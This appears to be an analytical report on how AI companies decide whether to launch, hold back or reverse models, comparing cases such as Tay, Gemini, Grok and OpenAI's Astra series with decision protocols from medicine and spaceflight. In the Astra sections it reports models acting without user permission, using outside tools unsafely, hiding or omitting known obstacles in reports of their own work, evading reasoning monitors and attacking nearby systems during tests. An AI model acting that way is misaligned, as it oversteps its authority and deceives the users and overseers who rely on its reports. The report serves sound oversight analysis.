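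| Apple's news summaries, October 2024 | "Beta" label; the BBC complained in December | About 13 weeks | Returned in September 2025 as an option, with a warning |
| Grok's new instructions, July 2025 | xAI had promised stricter reviews in May; review of this change unknown | 16 hours | xAI removed the instructions and old code |
| Removal of GPT-4o, August 2025 | Unknown | One day to the promised return | Available to paying users until February 2026 |
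| Grok's image editing, December 2025 | Unknown | About two weeks to the first restriction | Paying users only, then a block on undressing real people |

How quickly a company reverses a launch seems to depend on how visible the fault is. Tay and Grok posted insults in public, where anyone could take a screenshot. Apple's summaries of news alerts appeared on individual phones, and one falsely said, under the BBC's name, that a murder suspect had shot himself. Apple suspended the summaries for everyone about six weeks after the BBC complained. A launch group that counts on a quick rollback should therefore ask who would see a fault and whether they could report it.

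Past success also played a part in at least one of these launches. In *Learning from Tay's Introduction* (2016), Microsoft vice president Peter Lee wrote that the company's Chinese chatbot XiaoIce had about 40 million users, which made Microsoft curious about how such a system would do in a different culture. XiaoIce's record was real evidence, but it came from other users on other platforms. Tay's users found they could make it repeat and imitate abuse, and Lee called the failure to prepare for this attack a "critical oversight". A week after the withdrawal, staff accidentally put Tay back on Twitter during a test.

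### Gemini's images of people

Google's Gemini app began generating images of people in February 2024. Users who asked for pictures of historical groups, such as German soldiers of the Second World War, sometimes got images showing a historically implausible mix of ethnicities. Google paused the feature on February 22. The next day, Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive in charge, published an explanation titled *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*.

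Raghavan gave two causes. Google had tuned the model to show a range of people, because a user who asks for a picture of footballers probably doesn't want them all to look alike. But the tuning did not account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

The first cause is a correction that went too far. Earlier image generators had drawn mostly white people when users asked for, say, a doctor, and Google was trying to avoid this known fault. A test of whether it had succeeded would have used the requests on which the new version did well, so catching the new fault required testing requests for which the correction was unsuitable. When a team has fixed a fault, its launch review should also test for the opposite one.

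Raghavan did not say what tests Google had run, whether any tester had objected, or who had approved the launch. A few days later, in a memo to staff, the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised "improved launch processes", better evaluations and more attempts to provoke failures. This suggests that Google blamed its review as well as its model, but Pichai did not identify the step that failed.

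The pause itself was reasonable. Google switched off images of people and left the rest of the app running, so most users lost little. Google then took six months to restore the feature, which suggests that the fault was harder to fix than to notice. A team deciding whether to rely on a rollback should include the time needed to restore a feature in its estimate of *H*, because there may be no earlier version to return to.

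### Grok's 16 hours

In July 2025, Grok's account on X praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks in reply to users. According to xAI's apology, the company had changed the software around the model at about 11 p.m. on July 7, California time. It disabled the account's replies 16 hours later.

The change restored old instructions, including ones to match the tone of a user's post and not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. xAI said these instructions led Grok to put engaging users ahead of its own values and to repeat extremist views from their posts. The company stressed that the underlying language model was not at fault.

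If xAI is right, even a thorough review of the model before its release would have missed the problem, because the model had not changed. A few sentences of instructions can alter an AI system as much as weeks of training, but changing them looks like routine maintenance, and a company that holds launch reviews only for new models may not review the change. However, this account comes only from xAI, which had good reason to protect the model's reputation because it launched a new model, Grok 4, the day after it disabled the replies.

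xAI had already had a similar problem. In May, Grok had started raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, which had got round its review process, and promised extra checks and a monitoring team working day and night. The apology in July did not explain what those checks had made of the new change. The reversal was quick by the standards of the table, but a monitoring team that works through the night should not need until the afternoon.

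### Restricted releases: Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6

In 2026, some developers withheld or limited models before the public had seen them fail. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but gave it only to selected organisations, which could use it to find and repair security flaws in important software before attackers had a similarly capable model. In June, Anthropic released a safer version more widely. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, described that release as "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

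A restricted release suits a model whose main danger is misuse. It keeps *D* down, because the people with the greatest need get access first, and reduces *H*, because fewer people can misuse the model. It helps less if the model itself takes actions that nobody authorised, because a trusted customer's computers are as exposed to such actions as anyone else's.

On June 24, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the US government had asked for GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of trusted partners. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The request came out of talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy. According to Stan, the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

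OpenAI's policy gives the final decision to its chief executive. Officials who approve customers one at a time take over part of that decision. A company would find it hard to refuse a request for this arrangement, even if no law required it to agree. But perhaps nobody knows what evidence would end the restriction. By August the administration had briefed companies on a process for evaluating models before release, though Axios found that it left open how long a review would take and who would carry it out.

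### The Astra slowdown in August

On the evening of August 6, OpenAI concluded that it "cannot rule out" that an unreleased model called Astra had critical cyber capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

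OpenAI had only a few days of test results and the opinions of experts, but it did not require proof that Astra was dangerous and treated its uncertainty as a reason to act. Thiokol's managers had done the opposite when they called the O-ring data inconclusive and recommended a launch.

OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. By August 18 a significant number of tasks were still on hold. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work into the more secure environments first, so the pause delayed the search for faults less than other research. On August 28 it restarted the large training run it had kept on hold since the Hugging Face break-in.

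OpenAI had not announced a release date for Astra, so outsiders can't tell how many days the slowdown added, and the company didn't have to break a public promise. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay.

### The September release

By September 1, OpenAI had decided that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. In one expert test, the model built an attack that began with a web page, broke out of a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws during a benchmark meant to test it on known ones.

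OpenAI still judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. It had trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably and added monitors that read the model's reasoning and can stop an action. OpenAI gave two main comparisons with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Disallowed cyber requests refused when users tried to get round the safeguards | 59% | 91.5% |
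| Tests in which the model tried to attack nearby systems instead of solving a very hard task | 56% | 0% |

The first result still leaves 8.5% of the requests to the other safeguards. The second is impressive, but OpenAI does not give the number of tests. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the true rate at about 3% if there were 100 tests, and about 15% if there were 20. OpenAI had also modelled the test on the Hugging Face break-in, so it checked for a repeat of that incident better than for a new kind of misbehaviour.

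The release on September 3 was staged. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), selected organisations got GPT-6 Astra first and paying users were to follow within days. OpenAI kept the strongest cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers. It also expected its safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work at first, and knowingly accepted that disruption to users in return for a lower risk.

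Six days later, OpenAI added a warning to the model's system card that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings. The warning is correct, but readers needed it on launch day. A critical review, *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, argued that some of the card's claims went beyond the evidence and that some apparently better behaviour might be a warning sign. The review also mentioned that the next version, GPT-6.1, already existed.

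### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On September 28, after a Wall Street Journal report, it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas. It did poorly on tests of alignment, or how well it keeps to what people want. It also continued tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe (quoted in Reece, 2026, *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations*). Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, adds that the model tried to hide what it had or had not done.

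These faults may have come from the model's persistence, which OpenAI wanted. Jain said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence makes a model more useful on long tasks, but also more likely to look for ways around restrictions.

News organisations disagreed about what OpenAI had decided. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) called it a delay, and Gangwar thought the model might still come out. It has not, and the next Astra OpenAI released was GPT-6.2, on November 17, so "cancellation" is the better word.

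The rest of the series still went ahead. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* described a model that came close to GPT-6 Astra on several kinds of work at a fifth of the price. Schenck (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget*, dates its launch to September 29, one day after the cancellation. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, followed on October 26.

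### What had changed in GPT-6.2 Astra

GPT-6.2 Astra came with tighter safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. It was also OpenAI's first public model to reach the High threshold for AI self-improvement, according to Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. A reader who expects the system card to describe a repaired GPT-6.1 will be disappointed. The summary that Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes compares the new model with GPT-6 Astra instead:

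| Area | GPT-6.2 Astra compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Most alignment tests | Similar |
| Reports on its own work | More likely to leave out obstacles it knew about |
| Resistance to users who try to get round its safeguards | Worse in testing, so OpenAI adjusted what it refuses |
| Awareness of being tested | More signs of it |
| Monitoring of its written reasoning | Better at evading it in some tests |

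GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse on alignment than GPT-6 Astra, while GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, so if OpenAI used the same tests, it had reversed much of the decline. But leaving out known obstacles is a mild form of the dishonesty that helped to sink GPT-6.1, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on it, called "blocker deception". The monitoring results are more worrying, because OpenAI relies on monitors to catch behaviour that its training fails to prevent. The good results are also weaker evidence if the model recognises tests more often, because it may behave better in them than elsewhere. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with reporting the problems plainly but doubts that its precautions would be enough if it mattered most.

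OpenAI may have had good reasons to treat the two models differently. GPT-6.2's regressions may have been smaller, or its other safeguards may have made up for them. But the company does not appear to have published GPT-6.1's scores or the standard it failed to meet, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI learned from GPT-6.1 and held GPT-6.2 Astra to the same standard, or let the standard slip.

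### What made a no possible

Written criteria best explain the slowdown in August. OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, long before Astra existed, so nobody could dismiss the threshold as a rule invented on the eve of a launch, as Mulloy had done with the 53°F limit. The framework also required safeguards during development, which gave staff something specific to ask for.

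They explain the cancellation less well, since the public does not know how exact the bar was. The comparison with GPT-6 Astra probably helped. A reviewer who can say that the new model does worse than the old one on the same test has a much easier case than one who says it isn't safe enough. Associated Press reports that OpenAI's researchers had voiced concerns, but they also had poor test results to point to. The cancellation therefore does not show whether OpenAI would keep its May 2025 promise to block a launch on testers' impressions alone.

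A company can also change its criteria. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, according to Axios. Written rules make it harder to approve a launch on the day of the decision, but only while the people who wrote them still agree with them.

The nearby replacement probably mattered a great deal in September. Customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra, and a day later they could buy much the same ability for a fifth of the price. They waited between two and a half and seven weeks for a better Astra, from some date in October until November 17. If a replacement cuts *D* from 1 to 0.2 while *H* stays at 19, the cut-off falls from 5% to about 1%, so a launch with a risk between those two figures is no longer justified. Developers that release a model every few weeks can skip a launch in a way that a company with a single product can't.

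Competition gave OpenAI a reason to launch GPT-6.1 Astra anyway. Reece expected news of the cancellation to disappoint people who had been drawn to Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5.5, and OpenAI was about to hold its annual developer conference. But OpenAI had apparently not announced the model yet, so unlike Apple with Siri, it could cancel without taking back a promise.

Public attention was intense throughout. In August, the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) described security incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and efforts in Congress to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. A week before the cancellation, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had entered government websites without authorisation, among other things. Its president was due at a White House meeting on AI the day after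 the cancellation. Another incident then would have harmed OpenAI far more than usual, which raised *H*.

The same attention made a cancellation less embarrassing, and perhaps even useful. Reece presumed that OpenAI had coordinated the Journal's story to prepare developers for the news, which is a reasonable guess, since Jain gave an interview for the story. The faults were still real, but the good publicity makes the decision weak evidence of what OpenAI would do without public attention or a replacement ready.

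### Why known failures can mislead

Like the Challenger launch and the April 2025 GPT-4o update, the launches in the table of reversals became famous because something went wrong. The table leaves out launches that had no trouble, both the careful ones and the careless ones that were lucky.

In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 launches follow a careful review and 2% of them fail, while the other 100 follow a careless review and 20% of them fail. That makes 18 failures after careful reviews and 20 after careless ones, so 47% of failures follow a careful review, even though a launch is ten times as likely to fail after a careless one. A failure raises the chance that the review was careless from 10% to 53%, which is a good reason to investigate but not enough to blame anyone.

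People tend to judge decisions by their outcomes. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey had students judge other people's decisions about medical treatment and gambles. In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients but would relieve the patient's pain and was expected to lengthen his life. The students knew they had all the information the physician had, but they still rated the decision as better if the patient lived than if he died. The students Baron and Hershey asked said that outcomes should not affect such ratings, even though outcomes had affected their own.

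A group that launches when the chance of unreadiness is 4%, under a cut-off of 5%, is deciding correctly, even though about one in 25 such launches will go wrong. If managers punish the people responsible for that failure, reviewers will learn to demand far more certainty than the stakes justify. Praising successful launches without looking at how the group decided also rewards carelessness. Managers should still give outcomes some weight, because outsiders seldom know what the reviewers knew, and a failure can reveal that the reviewers never asked an obvious question. Google's failure to test historical pictures looks like such a case, though the missing test is far easier to name now than it was in January 2024.

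Decisions to hold back are even harder to judge. In Baron and Hershey's gambles, students rated a choice more highly when the rejected option turned out badly, but nobody sees how a cancelled launch would have turned out. GPT-6.1 Astra might have broken into somebody's systems within a week, or it might have annoyed a few users and saved many others some work. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by publishing the test results that led it to cancel the model and the scores it would have accepted.

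## Decision protocols and the evidence for them

A company that writes down acceptable scores before testing a model has less room to change its mind afterwards. Fixing criteria in advance is one of several protocols that psychologists, engineers and accident investigators recommend for risky decisions. Some change how a meeting runs, while others change who in the organisation can say no.

No published study appears to have tested any of these protocols on AI launches. The evidence comes from forecasting, hiring, surgery and spaceflight, so applying it to AI launches takes some guesswork.

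### Written estimates before discussion

Before anyone speaks, each reviewer writes down the probability that the system is not ready, and a reason. The chair shows everyone the estimates without names. The group discusses the reasons, starting with those behind the highest and lowest figures, and then each reviewer privately writes a second estimate. The group uses the mean or median of the second estimates. This procedure keeps the first speakers from setting everyone else's answer, as they did in the example of seven reviewers who spoke in turn.

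In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students to estimate facts about Switzerland, such as crime figures. When students could see one another's answers, their estimates moved closer together and they grew more confident, but the group did not become more accurate. A launch group that talks before its members record their own views may likewise mistake agreement for evidence that it is right.

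Discussion still helps if it comes after the first estimate. *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviews studies of the Delphi method, an anonymous version of this protocol. In five studies, Delphi groups did better than groups that simply talked. They did worse in one and about the same in two. They beat a plain average of separate estimates in 12 of 16 studies.

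The first round takes only perhaps ten minutes. But if all seven reviewers have read the same optimistic summary, their written estimates will share the same mistake. Reviewers may also be bad at putting numbers on doubts. Training can help a little. In *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour of training made forecasts 6% to 11% more accurate. However, those forecasts could be checked later, whereas a launch group never learns whether a system it held back was ready.

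### The premortem

The psychologist Gary Klein described the premortem in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). The leader tells the group to imagine that the plan has failed badly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure, then they take turns reading out one reason at a time until the list is complete. Afterwards the project's manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan. People who would otherwise look disloyal for criticising a launch can do so as part of the exercise.

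Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. He cited Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington's *Back to the Future* (1989), but their experiments don't support such a strong claim because they measured the reasons people produced, not the accuracy of forecasts. People who treated an outcome as certain gave longer explanations with more concrete reasons. It made little difference whether the event was in the past or the future. A longer list of reasons could include the real cause of a later failure, or it could only add wrong guesses.

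Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence* (2010). Participants assessed a plan for handling a flu epidemic, and a premortem lowered their confidence in it more than other ways of criticising it did. This would help an overconfident group, but it would make an overly cautious group even more cautious. The experiment did not establish whether the plan deserved less confidence.

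A premortem also fails if nobody acts on the risks it identifies. Staff at OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, so a premortem might well have identified it, but somebody would still have had to create a test for it.

### Scoring each question before the whole

A reviewer who likes a model's writing may judge its security too favorably. Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony (2019) propose a remedy in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*. The group first lists the few questions the decision depends on. Different people then gather the facts on each question and score it, as independently as possible. The group discusses each score separately, and nobody gives an overall view until all the scores are complete.

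The idea of delaying intuition comes from job interviews. In the 1950s, Kahneman had interviewers in the Israeli army rate recruits on six traits, one at a time, before giving an overall impression. These ratings predicted later performance better than the army's earlier free-form interviews. The final impression was also useful, so the lesson was to form it after rating the traits rather than leave it out.

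Later research on hiring supports this. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, by Paul Sackett and colleagues (2022), estimates the correlation between interview ratings and job performance at 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. In a structured interview, the interviewer also asks every candidate the same questions, so separate scoring explains only part of the gap. The results may also apply less well to launches, because an employer compares many people for similar jobs, while a launch group judges one system and its list of questions may miss the most important fault.

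Averaging the scores can hide a fatal weakness. A model that scores five out of five on four questions and one out of five on security averages 4.2 but may still be unfit to release. The group should therefore decide beforehand which low scores would stop a launch on their own.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

Some companies appoint a devil's advocate to argue against a plan. Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared devil's advocates with sincere dissenters in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001). Groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than groups with a devil's advocate. Dissenters assigned the role were less effective even when the group knew they really held the view. In a related experiment the same year, hearing a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for what they already believed.

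A devil's advocate may still be better than no opposition. In *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (1986), David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan found that groups using a devil's advocate made better recommendations on a business case than groups seeking consensus. But the consensus groups were happier with the process and more willing to work together again, which matters to a launch group that meets every few weeks.

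A company can use the written estimates to find someone who is sincerely worried, then give that person time to explain and a small budget for a test. If nobody is worried, an assigned critic is the best substitute, but colleagues may treat all of the critic's objections as part of the role, even the sincere ones.

### Release criteria fixed beforehand

A release criterion needs a measure, a limit, a date by which the test must be finished, and the name of whoever may grant an exception. The group writes all four before it sees any results. This guards against the drift in standards that led NASA to set its limit for O-ring erosion after finding the erosion.

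Medicine offers some evidence that writing down the standard in advance changes what people conclude. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, looked at large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, 2 out of 25 did. Public registration makes it hard to switch to a more flattering outcome after the trial, but other things also changed in those years, including the standard of care, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

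Criteria are less useful for catching faults nobody expected. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their AI systems. A model can therefore pass every criterion and still have an obvious fault that none of them covers.

It may be unclear whether a model has crossed even a carefully written limit. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that preset capability levels were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

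### How firm the written criteria are

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 includes a clause on rivals' releases. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and it must meet three conditions:

- It has to judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
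- It has to acknowledge the change publicly.
- It has to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

OpenAI reasons that a rival's careless release raises the danger for everyone, so strict safeguards at OpenAI would then prevent less harm. This makes sense if someone refused by one model can use the other. The last condition sets a minimum for OpenAI's safeguards, but only as high as the rival's.

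Small increases in risk can also add up. Suppose a careless release creates a 10% chance of severe harm within a year. Five other companies might each add one percentage point and decide that this is not meaningful, but together they would raise the risk to about 15%.

The framework has a larger gap at the Critical level. It describes in detail the capabilities that make a model Critical and requires the company to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. It doesn't define "adequate", so the company that wants to resume also sets the standard for resuming. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. But it was still rewriting its rules in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), and Astra apparently reached the Critical level before the update was finished.

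Anthropic's revision of February 24, 2026 went further by dropping its commitment to pause. The company cited the risk that less careful developers would set the pace, and added that one developer could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone. For example, it pointed to a report in which the research organisation RAND describes the highest level of protection against model theft as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have made compliance easy by defining its future safeguards loosely, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

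GovAI also supports the change because the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold. Declaring it could trigger costly safeguards or even a pause. A strict criterion can therefore lead people to interpret test results less honestly if they also bear the consequences of a failed test.

According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely saw the policy change as a broken promise, and some concluded that safety commitments by AI companies are worthless. GovAI's analysts agree that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also point out that a real pause would have signaled much more clearly than a published report how serious the company thought the danger was.

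Anthropic's old commitment to pause was weaker than many people believed. A footnote in the first version of the policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. The second version also allowed this when a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. GovAI's analysts had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still fault Anthropic for letting people believe that the promise was binding.

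Anthropic's new policy requires its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve a Risk Report when the argument for going ahead depends heavily on what rivals are doing. If the company has a clear lead with a model that could automate top-level research, it promises to delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It also plans a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its own procedures, but the review won't assess whether its decisions were good. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 8.

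Frequent revision can be reasonable, because a policy that never changed would soon describe the wrong risks. Readers of the changelog can at least see each change and judge the reason for it. The policy protects least when a company rewrites a criterion while a model is waiting for release. A rule that revisions apply only to the next model would help, but neither company's policy appears to include one.

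### An authority without a schedule

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority. The authority would be responsible for the technical requirements, decide what counted as an anomaly, verify that the shuttle was ready to launch, and have the sole power to grant waivers. Headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. CAIB wanted this separation because the safety staff NASA had strengthened after the Challenger accident still depended on the shuttle programme for resources.

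NASA set up such an authority under its chief engineer and soon reorganised it. The June 2006 launch review for the shuttle Discovery was an early test. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recorded a "no-go" because foam might still break off the external tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. Neither man appealed, because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery launched on July 4 and flew safely.

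The authority did not stop the 2006 launch, but the top official, who accepted the risk, knew exactly who objected and why, and had to explain his decision in public. Before Challenger, the launch director never learned about the engineers' recommendation.

The later record is only weak evidence that the reform worked. NASA flew 22 more shuttle missions after Columbia and lost none. But it had lost two of the first 113, so even if nothing had improved, there was a 68% chance that all 22 would return safely.

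AI companies have mostly not copied this separation. OpenAI's safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, who reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a newsletter critical of the change. Chen's memo mentioned that release cycles had become much shorter. One argument for the merger is that researchers and safety staff who work together may spot problems earlier. But when they disagree about a launch date, the first person who can settle it is also responsible for research progress. When the two employees warned OpenAI executives about poor monitoring, the executives cited the release schedule, according to a New York Times report reprinted by The Straits Times.

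A veto would be stronger than advice. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on an earlier version of the policy, proposes requiring four groups to approve a risky release, and argues that such a rule would have prevented the Challenger launch. The argument is only partly convincing, because Thiokol effectively had a veto that night. George Hardy had said he would not launch over the company's objection, but Thiokol's managers withdrew it within half an hour. A veto held by the engineers would probably have stopped the launch.

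Each additional veto also blocks more good systems. Suppose three people can each stop a launch, and each objects to 70% of bad systems and 10% of good ones. If they judge independently, only 2.7% of bad systems get through (0.3³), but the group blocks 27% of good ones (1 − 0.9³). A company that thinks this is too many may start appointing people who rarely object, and the veto will then rarely be used.

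### Checklists

A checklist guards against forgetting something everybody already knows. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. The items include confirming the patient's identity and having everyone introduce themselves.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Alex Haynes and colleagues, 2009) reported that deaths fell by almost half when eight hospitals around the world tested the list. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (David Urbach and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 100,000 operations before the change with as many after it, across 101 hospitals, and found no significant effect. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Arvid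 Haugen and colleagues, 2015) covered two Norwegian hospitals where departments introduced the list in a random order.

| Study | Complications without the checklist | With it | Deaths without the checklist | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes, eight hospitals | 11.0% | 7.0% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Urbach, 101 hospitals | 3.86% | 3.82% | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Haugen, two hospitals | 19.9% | 11.5% | 1.6% | 1.0% (not significant) |

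The studies by Haynes and Urbach compared hospitals before and after they adopted the checklist, so other improvements could have affected either result. The Norwegian study had a better design but was much smaller than Ontario's. Haynes and Urbach may have found different results because Haynes's eight hospitals had volunteered and trained their staff, while Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used the list. The Ontario hospitals reported very high rates, but the surgeon Lucian Leape suggested in an editorial that many teams had ticked the boxes without really doing the checks. Ontario's patients also had fewer complications to begin with, which left less to improve.

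An AI launch checklist might cover whether staff have tried the rollback, who will watch the system on the first night, and whether anyone has changed the instructions since the last test. The last item would have been relevant to Grok in July 2025, when its instructions had changed. Such a list takes minutes to read, but if a company demands a perfect completion rate, staff may fill it in while doing little actual checking.

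### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand criticism, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The developer states a claim, such as "this agent can't reach the internet during training", breaks it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each. A reviewer can then challenge a particular step instead of objecting to the launch in general.

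Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Their effect is hard to isolate because the industry changed much else at the same time. The engineer Nancy Leveson, in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), found little evidence that they work better than other approaches. She also warned that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to find reasons why it is.

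A Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, although the fleet had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They missed the danger that probably caused the fire and left unresolved about 40% of the hazards they had listed.

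OpenAI's guidelines of September 28, 2026 apply safety cases to training runs, not launches. OpenAI calls them "an aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability can bring unexpected behaviour. The Chinese journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI publishes safety guidelines for AI training"), describes the procedure:

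1. The team responsible for the run writes the safety case, which covers alignment training, containment and monitoring.
2. Another team member writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The first team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
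4. If staff don't acknowledge a high-priority alarm in time, the run pauses automatically. A new security flaw that undermines the safety case should also trigger a pause.

The dissent report addresses Leveson's worry. Nemeth's experiments suggest that an assigned critic will persuade colleagues less than a sincere one, but here the critic also has to produce a risk estimate, which the team can't simply ignore. The automatic pause is probably the strongest part, because nobody has to be brave enough to ask for it. The vetoes are less independent than CAIB would have liked, since at least two of the veto holders lead research. OpenAI was still introducing these measures when it published them, so they have no track record yet.

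David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, doubts that more rules will be enough. He left the company and argued in an essay on October 3 that its problem was its culture. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he thinks the sprint from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. OpenAI responds that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Robinson knows the reports better than almost anyone, and the Nimrod case supports him, because the people who prepared it followed a procedure without expecting to find anything. But culture is hard to change deliberately, and a rule that automatically pauses a run works even when the team is in a hurry.

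### Evaluators inside and a compulsory wait

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the law require developers of the most advanced models to assess risks and accept outside testing, with evaluators working inside the company. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training. After building a much stronger model, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

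The law would apply to every developer, which would reduce the competitive pressure that Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping the pause commitment. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to protect themselves. Anthropic could afford the requirements more easily than a small rival could. That is a reason to examine the details, but the tests could still be useful.

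A waiting period helps only if evaluators use it for testing. In the earlier example of a fault that turns up once in 200 hours of expert testing, a 60-day wait contains about 43 working days, which gives an 82% chance of finding the fault. A 90-day wait raises the chance to 92%. If the evaluators get access only in the last week, the rest of the wait delays the developer without helping to find faults.

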